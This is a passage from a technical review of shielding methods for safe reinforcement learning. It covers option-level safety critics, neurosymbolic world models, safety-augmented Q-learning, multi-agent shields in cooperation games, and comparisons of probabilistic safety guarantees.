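$$P(\text{safe} \mid s, o) = \mathbb{E}_{a, s'}\Big[P(\text{safe} \mid s, a)\,\big(\beta_o(s') + (1 - \beta_o(s'))\,P(\text{safe} \mid s', o)\big)\Big]$$

After one step, the option either ends, and no more risk is added, or it continues from the new state $s'$. Suppose an option drives a car through three cells to a junction, and the steps out of these cells have safeties of 0.9, 1 and 0.8. The option's safety from the first cell is $0.9 \times 1 \times 0.8 = 0.72$. Applying the recursion repeatedly finds this value from any starting guess, here 0.5 everywhere:

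| Cell | Safety of the step | Guess | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| Second | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Third | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Ascari and colleagues prove that this always works if the option is certain to end within some fixed number $N$ of steps. The recursion then has exactly one solution, called its *fixed point*, and reaches it after at most $N$ rounds. The proof shows that after $k$ rounds, the results from two starting guesses differ by at most the guesses' original difference times the probability that the option is still running after $k$ steps.

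The time limit on each option rules out options that wait in one place forever. If such an option has a step safety of 1, the recursion reduces to an equation setting the option's safety equal to itself, so every number between 0 and 1 is a solution.

### Learning the estimate from experience

The agent does not know which state will follow an action, but it can use the one that actually did. POS stores its current estimates, $\hat P(\text{safe} \mid s, o)$, in a *safety critic*, which is either a table or a small neural network. After each step, it computes a target and moves the estimate part of the way towards it:

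$$y_t = P(\text{safe} \mid s_t, a_t)\,\big[\beta_o(s_{t+1}) + (1 - \beta_o(s_{t+1}))\,\hat P(\text{safe} \mid s_{t+1}, o)\big]$$

The new estimate is a weighted average of the old one and the target, and the step size $\alpha_n$, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the target:

$$\hat P_{\text{new}} = (1 - \alpha_n)\,\hat P_{\text{old}} + \alpha_n\,y_t$$

This is *temporal-difference learning*, a standard way to estimate long-run quantities from single steps. The step size $\alpha_n$ is unrelated to the safety coefficient in PLPG. Suppose the car in the example above drives from the first cell to the second, where the current estimate is 0.8. The target is $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$. If the old estimate for the first cell is 0.5 and the step size is 0.1, the new estimate is $0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.72 = 0.522$. When the car reaches the junction, $\beta_o$ is 1 and the target is just the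 safety of the last step, 0.8.

The target reuses the shield's one-step query, however long the option is. On a laptop, 100,000 training steps on the paper's larger map took 182 seconds with the one-step shield, 156 seconds with a neural critic learned during training, and 104 seconds with a critic trained beforehand. On the smaller map, the critic learned during training was the slowest of the three, taking 193 seconds compared with 126 for the one-step shield.

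The fixed-point theorem applies to exact averages, so it does not guarantee that the critic, a neural network updated from samples, estimates safety correctly. Ascari and colleagues check these estimates with heat maps, which show low safety for options that lead into the danger areas. They do not report how far the estimates are from the true values, although the larger map has fewer than 15,000 combinations of cell, context and option, few enough to compute those values.

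### Tests in a simulated city

In the LogiCity experiments, the agent starts in a fixed cell and earns a reward of 1 for reaching a fixed goal. In half of the episodes it is school time, and pedestrians stand on the shortest route. An episode ends when the agent reaches the goal, commits a violation or reaches a step limit. The agent has four options, one for each direction, and each drives it to the next junction.

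The larger map has 43 by 43 cells and a military zone that the agent must never enter. The zone stretches from the right edge across two thirds of the map, so the agent needs at least 78 moves to reach a goal that would otherwise be 40 moves away. The smaller map, with 23 by 23 cells, is the stochastic one, where the car repeats its previous move with probability 0.3.

All the agents use PPO. Two of the five baselines choose single actions, one without a shield and one with the one-step probabilistic logic shield. The other three choose options without a shield: one has no safety mechanism, one receives a fixed penalty for each violation, and one uses a *Lagrangian* method, which adjusts the penalty during training to keep violations below a limit. Each agent trained for 500,000 steps with ten random seeds. The table shows how many fewer violations the POS agents had.

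| Map | Compared with | Critic trained beforehand | Critic learned during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Options, no safety mechanism | near zero violations | 87% fewer |
| Large | Options, Lagrangian | near zero violations | 83% fewer |
| Stochastic | Single actions, one-step shield | 98% fewer | 75% fewer |
| Stochastic | Options, fixed penalty | 99% fewer | 79% fewer |
| Stochastic | Options, Lagrangian | 99% fewer | 80% fewer |

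On the large map, neither the agent with the one-step shield nor the unshielded agent that chose single actions learned to reach the goal. This is probably because there is no reward until the goal, and an agent that explores by picking single moves at random will hardly ever complete a detour of 78 moves. Driving from junction to junction takes far fewer decisions. Results on this map are therefore weak evidence about which shield is safer, because an agent that stays near its starting point has few chances to break a rule.

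On the stochastic map, both shielded agents learned to reach the goal, which lies straight up the central road from the start. At school time, the pedestrians stand near the top of that road. The one-step shield lets the car drive up to them, since every step until then is safe. It then forbids the next move up, but the car makes that move anyway three times in ten. With POS, driving up that stretch of road is a single option that runs into the pedestrians, so its safety is close to 0 and the agent turns off earlier. This explanation follows from the layout and the rules, but the paper does not break the violations down by cause.

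The percentages correspond to small numbers of violations. The fixed-penalty and Lagrangian agents had about 94 and 77 violations in the tuning runs on this map. At that scale, the POS agent that learned its critic during training had roughly 15 to 20 violations in 500,000 steps, and the one-step shield had 60 to 80. The one-step shield was therefore only slightly safer than an unshielded agent with a well-tuned penalty.

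The comparison with the one-step shield also changes two things at once, the length of the decisions and the way the shield estimates safety. Testing an agent that chose options but shielded only their first step would have separated their effects. The comparisons with unshielded options come closer to isolating the critic's effect, and the reduction in those comparisons is about 80%.

The 98% figure probably excludes accidents that happened while the agent was collecting data to train the critic. The agent drives around to collect this data in a separate phase beforehand. The paper counts violations over the 500,000-step run that follows and doesn't mention including earlier accidents. This hardly matters in a simulator, but on a real road the 75% reduction would be the relevant figure, because it includes the accidents from which the critic learned.

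Some of those accidents may be avoidable. If the program gives a step a safety of 0, the target is 0 whatever happens next, so the software could update the critic without the car making the move. The published version of POS learns only from moves the car has made.

### What the option shield assumes

The designer supplies the options and has to know where the junctions are. Ascari and colleagues leave learning the options to future work. The rule that stopping is always safe holds when the pedestrians stand still, but it would be wrong for a car stopped on a railway crossing.

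With correct rules and noise-free sensors, every step here has a safety of exactly 0 or 1, so the experiments do not test what happens when uncertain step safeties are multiplied. The product is only correct if the risks at different steps are independent, given the route. For an option of ten steps, each with a safety of 0.9, the product is $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$. But these step safeties could also arise if the only danger is a 10% chance that the whole road is icy, and an icy road means a crash at the first step. The true safety is then 0.9. They could also arise if exactly one of the ten cells hides a deadly hole, and each is equally likely to be the one, in which case the true safety is 0.

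Multiplication also favours short options. At a safety of 0.99 per step, an option of ten steps has a safety of 0.90 and one of fifty steps has a safety of 0.61. The shield therefore raises the odds of choosing the short option over the long one by half, even if the agent will need five short options in a row to reach the same place at the same total risk.

Dead ends also remain a problem, because an option counts as safe if it ends without a violation, even if every road out of the junction it reaches is dangerous. The shield looks more than one step ahead, but no further than the end of the option. Shields that compute long-run safety from known dynamics, as in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), do not have this limit. SQRL, which Krishnan Srinivasan and colleagues published in 2020, learns a critic that estimates whether an action will eventually lead to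 failure. Ascari and colleagues object that SQRL treats every unsafe event as the end of the episode, which is unrealistic for a minor collision. However, a violation does end the episode in their own LogiCity tests, so SQRL would have been a natural baseline.

Perhaps the most serious drawback is that the critic loses some of the original shield's generality. Its inputs are the agent's coordinates and whether it is school time, and sensor readings for neighbouring cells affect it only through the training targets. A one-step shield detects new lava as soon as it is next to the agent, but a critic trained beforehand on one map would still rate a newly blocked road as safe. The shield also cannot interrupt an option halfway. The options here always make the same move until the next junction, and reweighting cannot change a policy with only one possible action, so the car would keep driving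 if a pedestrian stepped out after the option had begun.

The coordinates also omit part of the current state. On the stochastic map, the next move depends partly on the previous one, which is not among the critic's inputs, so the critic has to average over the ways the car might have arrived. Ascari and colleagues point out that an option's safety does not depend on the high-level policy, so data from any policy can train the critic. When the previous move is hidden, this is only approximately true, because the average changes with the routes the agent tends to take.

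### Sampling possible futures

The other Leuven approach keeps a model of how the world changes but avoids exact inference over the whole sequence. *Relational Neurosymbolic Markov Models* (De Smet, Venturato and colleagues, 2024) describes a sequence of symbolic states, such as the positions of an agent and its enemies, in which each state depends only on the one before. Each transition can follow logical rules, a neural network or a mixture of both. For example, a programmer who knows how far a monster can move but not where it tends to go can write the known limit as a rule and have a network learn the rest.

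Their software uses a *particle filter*, which represents uncertainty with a set of sampled states called particles. An ordinary particle filter moves each particle forward at random, then discards those that fit the evidence badly and copies those that fit well. This copying blocks the gradients needed for training. The new version computes the exact distribution of each particle's next state given the evidence, then samples from it. The evidence can be an observation or a requirement, such as the agent still being alive.

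Sampling makes each step take much less computation. If two objects can each be in any of 100 cells, there are 10,000 joint states, and an exact calculation has to cover 100 million pairs of present and next state. Using 100 particles reduces the number of pairs to a million. If the two objects move independently given the present state, the software can treat them separately, which reduces the number to 20,000.

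In one test, the models learned to generate pictures of an agent following a list of ten moves. On a 10-by-10 grid, the agent was in the right place in 90% of the generated pictures, compared with 31% for a transformer, a common neural network for sequences. De Smet and colleagues could also add a rule after training. When they made the area to the right of the start forbidden, the agent in the pictures stayed where it was whenever a move would have taken it there, then continued with the remaining moves.

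A second test is closer to what a shield needs. The model predicted whether enemies would kill the agent, given the agent's starting position and planned moves. The model was given the movement rules but not the enemies' behaviour. After training on ten-step sequences with one enemy, it reached a balanced accuracy of 64% on similar sequences, compared with 76% for a transformer and 50% for guessing. The rules helped on unfamiliar cases. With two enemies, twenty steps and a larger grid, the model scored 77% and the transformer 42%. Across all eight settings, the model scored between 57% and 78%. These results are useful for research on generalization, but a shield using such estimates would often misjudge which plans are deadly.

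Venturato plans to use these models to build multi-step shields, which would condition the agent's next action on safety at every step up to some horizon. In the example with the dead end, no agent that goes right survives both steps, so the shield would give that action a probability of 0. The agent would always go left and survive 90% of the time. Similarly, a MiniHack agent could learn to lure monsters away before heading for the staircase.

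His thesis uses two inequalities to state that, over any time horizon, the new policy should be safer than the one-step shield, and the one-step shield safer than no shield. As printed, the first inequality compares the chance of surviving many steps with the chance of surviving one, so it cannot hold in general. Comparing all three policies over the same horizon makes more sense, but then the second inequality can fail, since in the dead-end example the one-step shield lowers survival from 45% to 43%. If the probabilities are exact, the new policy is at least as safe as no shield over the whole horizon, by the same argument as for one step. With a limited number of particles, this holds only approximately.

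A filter updates its beliefs with evidence up to the present, but a shield for longer horizons has to let future safety affect the current choice. This requires *smoothing*, which passes information from later steps back to earlier ones and which Venturato lists as future work.

He and De Smet presented the idea in an extended abstract at a Benelux conference in 2024. The December 2025 thesis reports that "early experiments show promise" but gives no figures and leaves the comparison with one-step shields to later work. No measurements of such a shield seem to have appeared since.

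### Replacing hand-written dynamics

A shield that samples possible futures also needs rules for how things move, which one-step shields mostly do without. Two 2026 papers from Leuven describe attempts to learn such rules, but neither tests safety.

*Neurosymbolic Action Model Learning under Partial Observability* (Kikaj, De Smet and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that learns what each action requires and changes from sequences of five to ten images in which parts of the scene are hidden. With randomly hidden regions, the system recovered 88 of the 90 relations that define the actions in six puzzle-like domains, compared with 61 for the previous best method. It also invented many relations, recognizing only about 36 of the 101 cases in which an action had nothing to do with a fact. The training data contain only successful actions, so if a fact was true every time an action was taken,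 the system cannot tell whether the action needed it. Invented requirements would make a shield too strict, and invented effects would make it predict the wrong next state. Without failures in the data, the system also cannot learn how often a move slips.

In *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models*, Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026) train a neural network to predict how the environment will develop, together with a few named properties such as the agent's position. A user can then define a new goal in terms of these properties, and the agent can plan for it without further training. Hazards could in principle be defined the same way, but the experiments cover only new destinations and new positions for boxes. Planning succeeded in 76% of the tests with a fully supervised model and in 79% with a perfect simulator, so most failures came from the search rather than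 errors in the learned model. On the hardest task in the largest 3D environment, the learned models never reached the goal.

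## Value-based learning and several agents

All the shielded agents trained in Leuven learn with PPO and act alone. In *Think Smart, Act SMARL!*, Chatterji and Acar (2024) of the University of Amsterdam extend the method to other learning algorithms and to groups of agents. They revised the study for publication at the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence in 2025.

### A safety term for Q-learning

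PPO adjusts the action probabilities directly. *Value-based* methods instead learn a value $Q(s,a)$, which estimates the total discounted reward the agent will collect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$. The agent derives its action probabilities from these values. Under the *ε-greedy* rule, it takes the action with the highest value, except on a fraction ε of steps, when it picks an action at random. Under the *softmax* rule, actions with higher values get more probability. The shield can reweight the probabilities as before in both cases.

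Training moves each value towards a target made up of the reward just received and the estimated value of what comes next. Chatterji and Acar add the safety term from PLPG and call the result *probabilistic logic temporal-difference learning* (PLTD). It minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r_t + \gamma X - Q_\theta(s_t, a_t)\big)^2 - \alpha \log P_{\pi^+}(\text{safe} \mid s_t)\Big]$$

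In Q-learning, $X$ is the highest value of any action in the next state, $\max_{a'} Q_\theta(s_{t+1}, a')$. In SARSA, $X$ is the value of the action the agent took next, $Q_\theta(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1})$. The squared error replaces PLPG's policy gradient, so only the safety term carries over from PLPG's training rule.

With softmax, the safety term changes what the Q-values mean by moving them away from the true returns. In the lava example, assume that the Q-values are the raw softmax scores and that experience is drawn from the shielded policy. At the example's action probabilities, the two parts of the loss then balance when the value of moving right is about $0.44\alpha$ below its true return. The safety term lowers this value as a penalty would, but the agent doesn't have to incur the penalty first.

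With ε-greedy, the term should have almost no effect. A small change in the values rarely changes which action ranks first, so the gradient of the action probabilities is zero nearly everywhere. The shield still reweights the actions, but when ε is small the policy puts nearly all its probability on one action, so reweighting changes it little.

Chatterji and Acar tested PLTD with a single agent in CartSafe, where a cart balances a pole and should stay in the middle half of the screen. When the cart is outside that zone, the shield assigns a safety value to pushing it further out, which falls from 0.5 at the zone's border to 0 at the edge of the screen. By the shield's own estimate, shielded PPO agents became almost perfectly safe within ten training episodes, while the unshielded PPO agent ended with a safety of about 0.88. The shield made no significant difference for the value-based agents.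 Most of them already scored above 0.9, which left little room for improvement. The softmax agents did not clearly improve either, so ε-greedy cannot fully explain the lack of benefit.

### Where PLTD converges

Chatterji and Acar prove convergence for the *tabular* case, in which the agent stores a separate value for every state and action. As in the convergence result for PLPG, the safety information must be perfect, with every action's safety exactly 0 or 1. The agent must also try every safe action infinitely often and never take an unsafe one. The values then converge to the best returns available from safe actions alone. The safety term is zero under these conditions, so the theorem is about ordinary Q-learning and SARSA restricted to safe actions.

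For Q-learning, the proof also takes the maximum in the target over safe actions only. Chatterji and Acar call this a minor change of notation, but the printed loss function takes it over all actions, and the difference can matter. Suppose all values start at 0, and a safe move leads to a state where the shield forbids one action and the only other action loses 10 points. The agent never takes the forbidden action, so that action's value stays at 0 and the target never reflects the 10 lost points. The agent keeps preferring the move into this state to a move that loses one point. SARSA avoids the problem because its target uses an action that the shielded policy chose.

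Chatterji and Acar cite a 1996 result of John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy to extend the claim to linear function approximation, where each value is a weighted sum of features. That result concerns estimating the value of a fixed policy, so it gives little support to the claim for Q-learning, which can diverge in the linear case. They leave convergence open for neural networks, which all the experiments use.

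### One shield for each agent

In the version with several agents, each agent has its own policy, sensors and ProbLog program. At every step, each agent's shield reweights that agent's action probabilities before the agents act. Each extra agent adds one shield, so the computation needed for shielding grows only linearly with the number of agents.

In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021), ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues earlier used one central shield that checks the joint action of all the agents and, if it is unsafe, changes as few agents' actions as possible. The computation needed to build such a shield grows exponentially with the number of agents, and four agents with five actions each already have 625 joint actions. Their second design divides the joint states among several shields, each responsible for a few agents at a time. They also point out that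 when several agents learn at once, each agent's environment keeps changing, which breaks an assumption of single-agent convergence proofs. The PLTD theorem therefore does not cover these games.

Chatterji and Acar's joint guarantee is the single-agent result applied to each agent. On average, no agent is less safe than it would be without a shield, as estimated by its own shield. This does not make any particular step safe, and the risks add up across the group. If five agents are each independently safe at a step with probability 0.99, all five are safe with probability of about 0.95.

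Individual shields can even make the group less safe. Suppose two robots meet in a corridor and collide if they choose the same side. One goes north with probability 0.9 and the other goes south with probability 0.9, so they avoid a collision 82% of the time. If both robots then get a shield that forbids the north side because the floor there is wet, they both go south and always collide, even though each is perfectly safe by its own shield's estimate.

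Separate shields can prevent this kind of accident by being cautious, but their caution can also rule out the best joint action. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) describes two agents that each choose 0 or 1, where the only unsafe outcome is that both choose 1. If each shield forbids any action that could be unsafe for some choice by the other agent, both agents must choose 0, even if the team's reward is highest when only the first chooses 1. Adalat and colleagues solve this with contracts, in which the second agent commits to 0 so that the first can choose 1, and software verifies all the commitments together. A designer could write such commitments into two ProbLog programs, but Chatterji and Acar's method does not check that the programs are compatible.

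### Stag-Hunt and Centipede

The multi-agent games that Chatterji and Acar chose involve no danger. As in Key Room, "safe" means playing the way the designer wants.

In Stag-Hunt, two players each choose to hunt a stag or a hare. The reported results imply that each gets 5 points if both hunt the stag and 2 if both hunt hares. If they choose differently, the stag hunter loses 1 point and the hare hunter gets 3. The game has three *Nash equilibria*, combinations of strategies in which no player gains by changing strategy alone: both hunt the stag, both hunt hares, or each hunts the stag 60% of the time. In Centipede, a shared pot grows as long as both players continue, and a player who stops takes slightly more than half. Perfectly rational players would stop at once, because each expects the other to stop first.

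| Game and agents | Mean return in training | Share of preferred actions |
|---|---|---|
| Stag-Hunt, PPO, no shield | 1.99 | 0.01 |
| Stag-Hunt, PPO, shield for "always stag" | 5.00 | 1.00 |
| Stag-Hunt, PPO, shield for the 60/40 mixture | 2.57 | 0.58 |
| Centipede, PPO, no shield | 42.35 | 0.83 |
| Centipede, ε-greedy Q-learning, no shield | 34.62 | 0.68 |
| Centipede, either algorithm, with shield | 100.50 | 1.00 |

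The perfect scores follow from the shields. The Stag-Hunt shield has one substantive rule, that hunting hares is unsafe, and the Centipede shield has the same kind of rule against stopping. Each shield permits only one action, so an untrained network would score just as well. Centipede is the only multi-agent game in which Chatterji and Acar used PLTD. Its shield makes the policy safety 1, so the safety term in the loss is zero there too, and CartSafe remains the only test of that term.

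The 60/40 shield has to hold the agents at a mixture that ordinary PPO drifts away from. Its sensors compare the agent's last 50 actions with the target mixture, and an action becomes less safe as the difference grows. The formula as printed can't work, because it uses absolute differences. An agent that has hunted the stag 80% of the time is 0.2 above the target for stags and 0.2 below it for hares, so both actions get a safety of 0.8 and the shield changes nothing. The shielded agents did reach 58%, so the software presumably uses another formula, such as one that lowers the safety of only the overused action.

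### The public goods game

In the public goods game, each of two players starts a round with 2 coins and either invests or keeps them. A factor $f$ multiplies the invested coins, and the players split the result equally. The factor varies between rounds, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation 1.

The shield estimates $\mu$ from past rounds and treats keeping the coins as unsafe if the estimate is at least 1, and investing as unsafe otherwise. It applies this rule fully when the current factor equals the estimated mean, and more weakly the further the factor is from the mean. When the factor is one standard deviation away, the disfavoured action has a safety of 0.68. Unshielded agents responded to each round's factor, keeping their coins when it was below 1 and investing when it was above 2. Shielded agents settled on one behaviour for the whole game, and their rewards varied less. At a mean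 of 0.5, they earned slightly less than unshielded agents because they passed up the occasional profitable round.

Chatterji and Acar say this shield guides agents to the expected Nash equilibrium, but for means between 1 and 2 it guides them away from that equilibrium. At a mean of 1.5, two players who both invest get 3 coins each, but a player who keeps their coins while the other invests gets 3.5. Keeping the coins is also better for a player if the other keeps theirs. Investing is better for the pair, so here the shield encodes a preference for cooperation rather than a prediction of rational play.

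### Weak and strong shields

The grid version of Stag-Hunt is the hardest test. Two agents move for 200 steps on a five-by-five grid with one stag and two plants. Each agent gets 10 points when they catch the stag together, gets 2 for harvesting a plant, and loses 2 for attacking the stag alone.

The *weak* shield acts only when both agents are next to the stag, and then treats any move that does not approach the stag as unsafe. The *strong* shield also requires an agent to walk towards a distant stag and wait beside it until the other agent arrives. The counts below are totals for both agents, so a successful joint hunt counts twice.

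| Shield | Plants | Successful hunts | Attacks alone | Return per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.7 | 0.1 | 5.5 | 13.7 |
| Weak | 18.7 | 12.8 | 14.3 | 68.5 |
| Strong | 11.3 | 77.3 | 11.1 | 386.9 |

The weak shield is the better evidence for the method. It covers one situation, which the agents had to learn to reach on their own. Their return was still five times that of the unshielded agents, though it varied widely between runs. The strong shield is close to a complete hand-written strategy for catching stags, and leaves the agent little choice beyond which way to go first when the stag is diagonal to it. Chatterji and Acar compare the shields only with unshielded learners. Another natural comparison would have been an agent that follows these rules at random without learning.

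Attacking the stag alone is the closest thing to an accident in this game, and agents with either shield did it more often than agents without one. They also attempted far more hunts. Nearly all attempts failed without a shield, about half failed with the weak shield, and one in eight failed with the strong one. A designer who wanted more cooperation would consider this a success. But if attacking alone could kill the hunter, the unshielded agents would be the safest of the three groups, even though the shielded agents had mean safety scores of 0.96 and 0.95 under the shields' own rules.

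### When only some agents have shields

Chatterji and Acar also varied the number of shielded agents in a group from none to all five. In the five-player public goods game, a simple shield made its agent always invest. Cooperation increased with the number of shields, as did rewards where $\mu$ was between 1 and 5. Part of the increase in cooperation is automatic, since three agents that must invest already guarantee 60% cooperation. In the grid game, where the partly shielded groups used the strong shield, the number of stags caught also rose with each additional shield.

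The effect was largest when all the agents shared one policy network and one *critic*, the network that PPO uses to estimate returns. With this sharing, shielding two of the five agents in the grid game was enough to increase cooperation markedly. Unshielded agents can learn the shielded agents' behavior through the shared weights. Sharing networks would work for a fleet with a single owner, but not for cars from competing manufacturers.

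It is unclear how the network learns the habits in the public goods game. Chatterji and Acar write that the shielded agents still receive learning signals from a shield that permits only one action. Under the PLPG formula they should receive none, because both gradients are zero for such a shield. The software may apply the safety loss to the base policy, which could also explain the Leuven results for perfect sensors.

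The shared habits can also be harmful. At a mean factor of 0.5, each invested coin returns only half a coin to the group on average. Agents with shared networks still cooperated the most, and average rewards fell as the number of shields grew.

### Shields that carry norms

Chatterji and Acar argue that independent learners often settle on an outcome that is worse for everyone, and that a designer who knows a better one can use a shield to steer them towards it with a few readable rules. The rules need only a few facts about the state and work with any kind of network. The argument is reasonable for games like Stag-Hunt, where cooperation is stable once it starts but the agents rarely find it on their own.

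However, the designer must already know which outcome is better, and the games reward exactly the behaviour that most of the shields prescribe. The high returns therefore show that agents follow a good rule when they have one. Chatterji and Acar acknowledge that their approach depends on expert-defined constraints, which may contain biases or gaps and become hard to write for complex and changing systems.

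Some real norms also apply only once another has been broken, a structure that these games lack. Robohub's *Combining MORL with restraining bolts to learn normative behaviour* gives the example of a driver who must keep 10 metres from the cars in front and behind, and who must slow down if the car behind gets closer than that. Such rules cause trouble for many methods that enforce logical constraints. A ProbLog shield that treated every breach as certainly unsafe would have the same trouble, because every action would have a safety of 0 once the gap fell below 10 metres.

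Softer rules would avoid this. Suppose each broken rule makes a step unsafe with probability 0.9, independently of the other. When the car behind is too close, slowing down breaks one rule and has a safety of 0.1, while carrying on breaks both and has a safety of 0.01, so the shield multiplies the odds of slowing down by ten. But dead ends would remain a problem. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) notes the same problem with supervisors that give an agent a list of permitted actions.

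## What is guaranteed, compared with shields built from a model of the environment

Papers on shielding use "guarantee" for promises of very different strength, and the table compares three. A *bad state* is one that breaks the safety specification, such as the agent standing in lava.

| Guarantee | What holds, whatever policy the agent proposes | Shields that offer it |
|---|---|---|
| No violations | The agent reaches a bad state with probability 0 | Alshiekh and colleagues' shields, VSRL |
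| Bounded risk | The agent reaches a bad state with probability at most $\nu$ over the whole run | Some shields built from a probabilistic model |
| No added risk | In each state, the next step is at least as safe as without the shield, by the shield's own estimates | Probabilistic logic shields |

The first guarantee is the special case of the second where $\nu = 0$. The third does not limit risk, and shielding can increase the real risk when the estimates are wrong or the danger is more than one step ahead.

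All three guarantees assume that the model or safety program is correct. They differ in what follows if it is.

### The "strong guarantees" of the MiniHack shields

Debot and colleagues use the phrase "strong guarantees" twice in the abstract of their MiniHack paper, but they don't define it or prove a theorem. Whether the phrase is justified depends on the game.

In Cliff, the shield rules out every step into lava, so the agent never enters lava as long as its policy gives some safe move a positive probability. This is the strongest guarantee in the table, although a rejection-based shield with the same sensors would also provide it.

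In Lava Lake, a move towards lava has a safety of 0.1. If the base policy always makes that move, reweighting changes nothing and the agent dies with probability 0.9. The shield therefore can't guarantee any risk limit below 0.9 for every policy. A trained agent will usually do much better, but its safety depends on training as well as the shield.

### Blocking actions that are too risky compared with the best one

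Jansen and colleagues build a shield from a Markov decision process and a temporal logic formula. Their agent moves around a map among *adversaries*, other moving things it does not control. Their examples include a taxi in traffic and a service robot among transport vehicles in a factory.

The software observes each adversary on small training maps. It counts how often the adversary takes each route in a given situation, for example when the agent is near and to the north, and turns these counts into probabilities. It then combines the probabilities with the map of interest to form an MDP whose states record the positions of the agent and adversaries and whose turn it is. The MDP leaves out rewards because tracking which ones remain would make the number of states grow exponentially. In the experiments, the reduced models were at least ten orders of magnitude smaller than the full ones.

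Next, a *model checker*, a program that verifies properties of a formal model, computes the risk of each action. This is the probability of ever reaching a bad state after taking the action, assuming that the agent plays as safely as possible from then on. The shield permits action $a$ in state $s$ if

$$\delta \cdot \text{risk}(s,a) \le \min_b \text{risk}(s,b)$$

where $\delta$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. Suppose three actions have risks of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.20. With $\delta = 0.5$, the limit is $0.02/0.5 = 0.04$, so the shield blocks only the third. With $\delta = 1$ it permits only the safest action, and with $\delta = 0$ it permits everything.

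Because the limit is relative, the shield always leaves the agent at least one action, even when every action is dangerous. But the limit can be too strict or too lax. If the safest action has no risk, any $\delta$ above 0 blocks every action with the slightest risk. If the safest action has a risk of 0.5, a $\delta$ of 0.5 permits every action.

Jansen and colleagues prove that, if the MDP is correct, their shield never raises the lowest risk the agent could achieve, because it never removes the safest action. This guarantee does not limit the agent's actual risk, as an example from Heck and colleagues shows. Suppose an agent passes three gates. At each of the first two, it can choose between a safe path and a shortcut with a 10% chance of death. The third gate carries a 10% risk whatever the agent does. The lowest possible risk is 0.10, and taking one shortcut raises it to 0.19. With $\delta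 = 0.5$, the shield permits both shortcuts, because 0.19 is less than twice 0.10. An agent that takes both has a total risk of 0.271, even if the designer wanted at most 0.2.

A probabilistic logic shield does little better here. If the base policy takes each shortcut half the time, reweighting its actions by one-step safety lowers the total risk from 18.8% to 18.3%. If the policy always takes the shortcuts, the risk stays at 27.1%.

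Jansen and colleagues' shield needs the map, the set of bad states and a probability for every move of every adversary. When the agent acts, it also needs everyone's exact position. The ProbLog program for Stars needs only the direction of each move and four sensor readings, which can be uncertain.

With the fuller model, a shield can recognize a trap many moves ahead. The model also describes opponents better. The Leuven program for Pacman treats every cell a ghost could reach as dangerous, whereas Jansen and colleagues' model estimates how likely the ghost is to go there, so a shield using it can distinguish good escapes from bad ones.

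### Why a shield cannot be both safe and fully permissive

An ideal shield would turn every policy into one whose risk is at most $\nu$, and leave every policy that already meets this limit unchanged. Heck and colleagues call these properties *strong safety* and *strong permissiveness*. When $\nu$ is 0, the classical shield has both. Heck and colleagues prove that for every $\nu$ strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state MDP in which no shield has both, even with a perfect model of the MDP and the full history of the current run.

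To prove this, suppose a coin flip sends the agent to one of two rooms, each with a safe action and a fatal one, and the designer accepts a risk of 0.5. A policy that chooses the fatal action in only one of the rooms has a risk of exactly 0.5, so the shield should not interfere with it. But a policy that chooses the fatal action in both rooms is certain to kill the agent. When the agent proposes the fatal action in one room, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done in the other. If the shield permits the fatal action in both rooms, it is unsafe, and if it blocks the action in either room, it interferes with an acceptable policy.

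Heck and colleagues also define weaker versions of the two properties. *Weak safety* requires the shielded agent's choices so far to be consistent with some policy that meets the limit. *Weak permissiveness* lets the shield intervene only if the agent's choices so far are consistent with some policy that exceeds the limit. These definitions imply that a probabilistic logic shield guarantees neither property. The Lava Lake policy above violates weak safety at any limit below 0.9. Weak permissiveness fails, for example, in a single decision between actions with risks of 1% and 2% when the limit is 5%. No policy could exceed the limit, but the shield still changes the probabilities of the actions. Heck and colleagues show that Jansen and colleagues' shields lack both properties too.

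Given this impossibility, a designer who needs strong safety has to accept a shield that sometimes interferes unnecessarily. Heck and colleagues' *online shield* is designed to limit this interference. It starts by permitting only the safest actions. After each episode, it checks the choices it has blocked and permits each one from then on if even the worst policy the shield would then allow stays within the limit. In the coin example, it might eventually permit the fatal action in the first room, but it would then have to keep blocking that action in the second.

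The table shows some results for agents trained only for reward. Each entry gives the risk under the shield and the share of actions it permitted. The relative shield here is a variant that blocks an action if its risk exceeds the lowest risk of any action by more than a fixed amount.

| Task | Risk without a shield | Limit | Classical shield | Relative shield | Online shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
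| Slippery corridor | 0.125 | 0.1 | 0 / 2% | 0 / 2% | 0.100 / 20% |
| Battery management | 0.479 | 0.05 | 0 / 77% | 0.479 / 100% | 0.047 / 84% |
| Drone delivery | 0.240 | 0.05 | 0 / 21% | 0.001 / 21% | 0.049 / 25% |
| Drone delivery | 0.240 | 0.2 | 0 / 21% | 0.240 / 100% | 0.160 / 54% |

The relative shield tends to behave either like the classical shield or like no shield. The online shield stays within the limit and uses most of the risk that the designer allows, but it still blocks many actions. A more cautious drone agent had a risk of 0.014 without a shield, far below the limit of 0.2, but the online shield rejected 19% of its actions.

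The online shield needs modest computing resources. In the smaller drone task, it handled about 700 decisions a second and used 432 megabytes of extra memory, compared with 2,700 decisions a second and 2 megabytes for the classical shield. The more serious requirement is a finite MDP with every transition probability known. The largest MDP in these tests had 87,000 states.

### Giving the agent a risk budget

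A shield can avoid the problem of the two rooms if the agent has to declare in advance how much risk it will take in each. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Edwin Hamel-De le Court and others at Imperial College London, works this way. The agent's state includes a *budget*, a number between 0 and 1 that limits the probability of ever reaching a bad state from there. With each action, the agent also chooses a budget for every state that might follow. The shield enforces two rules:

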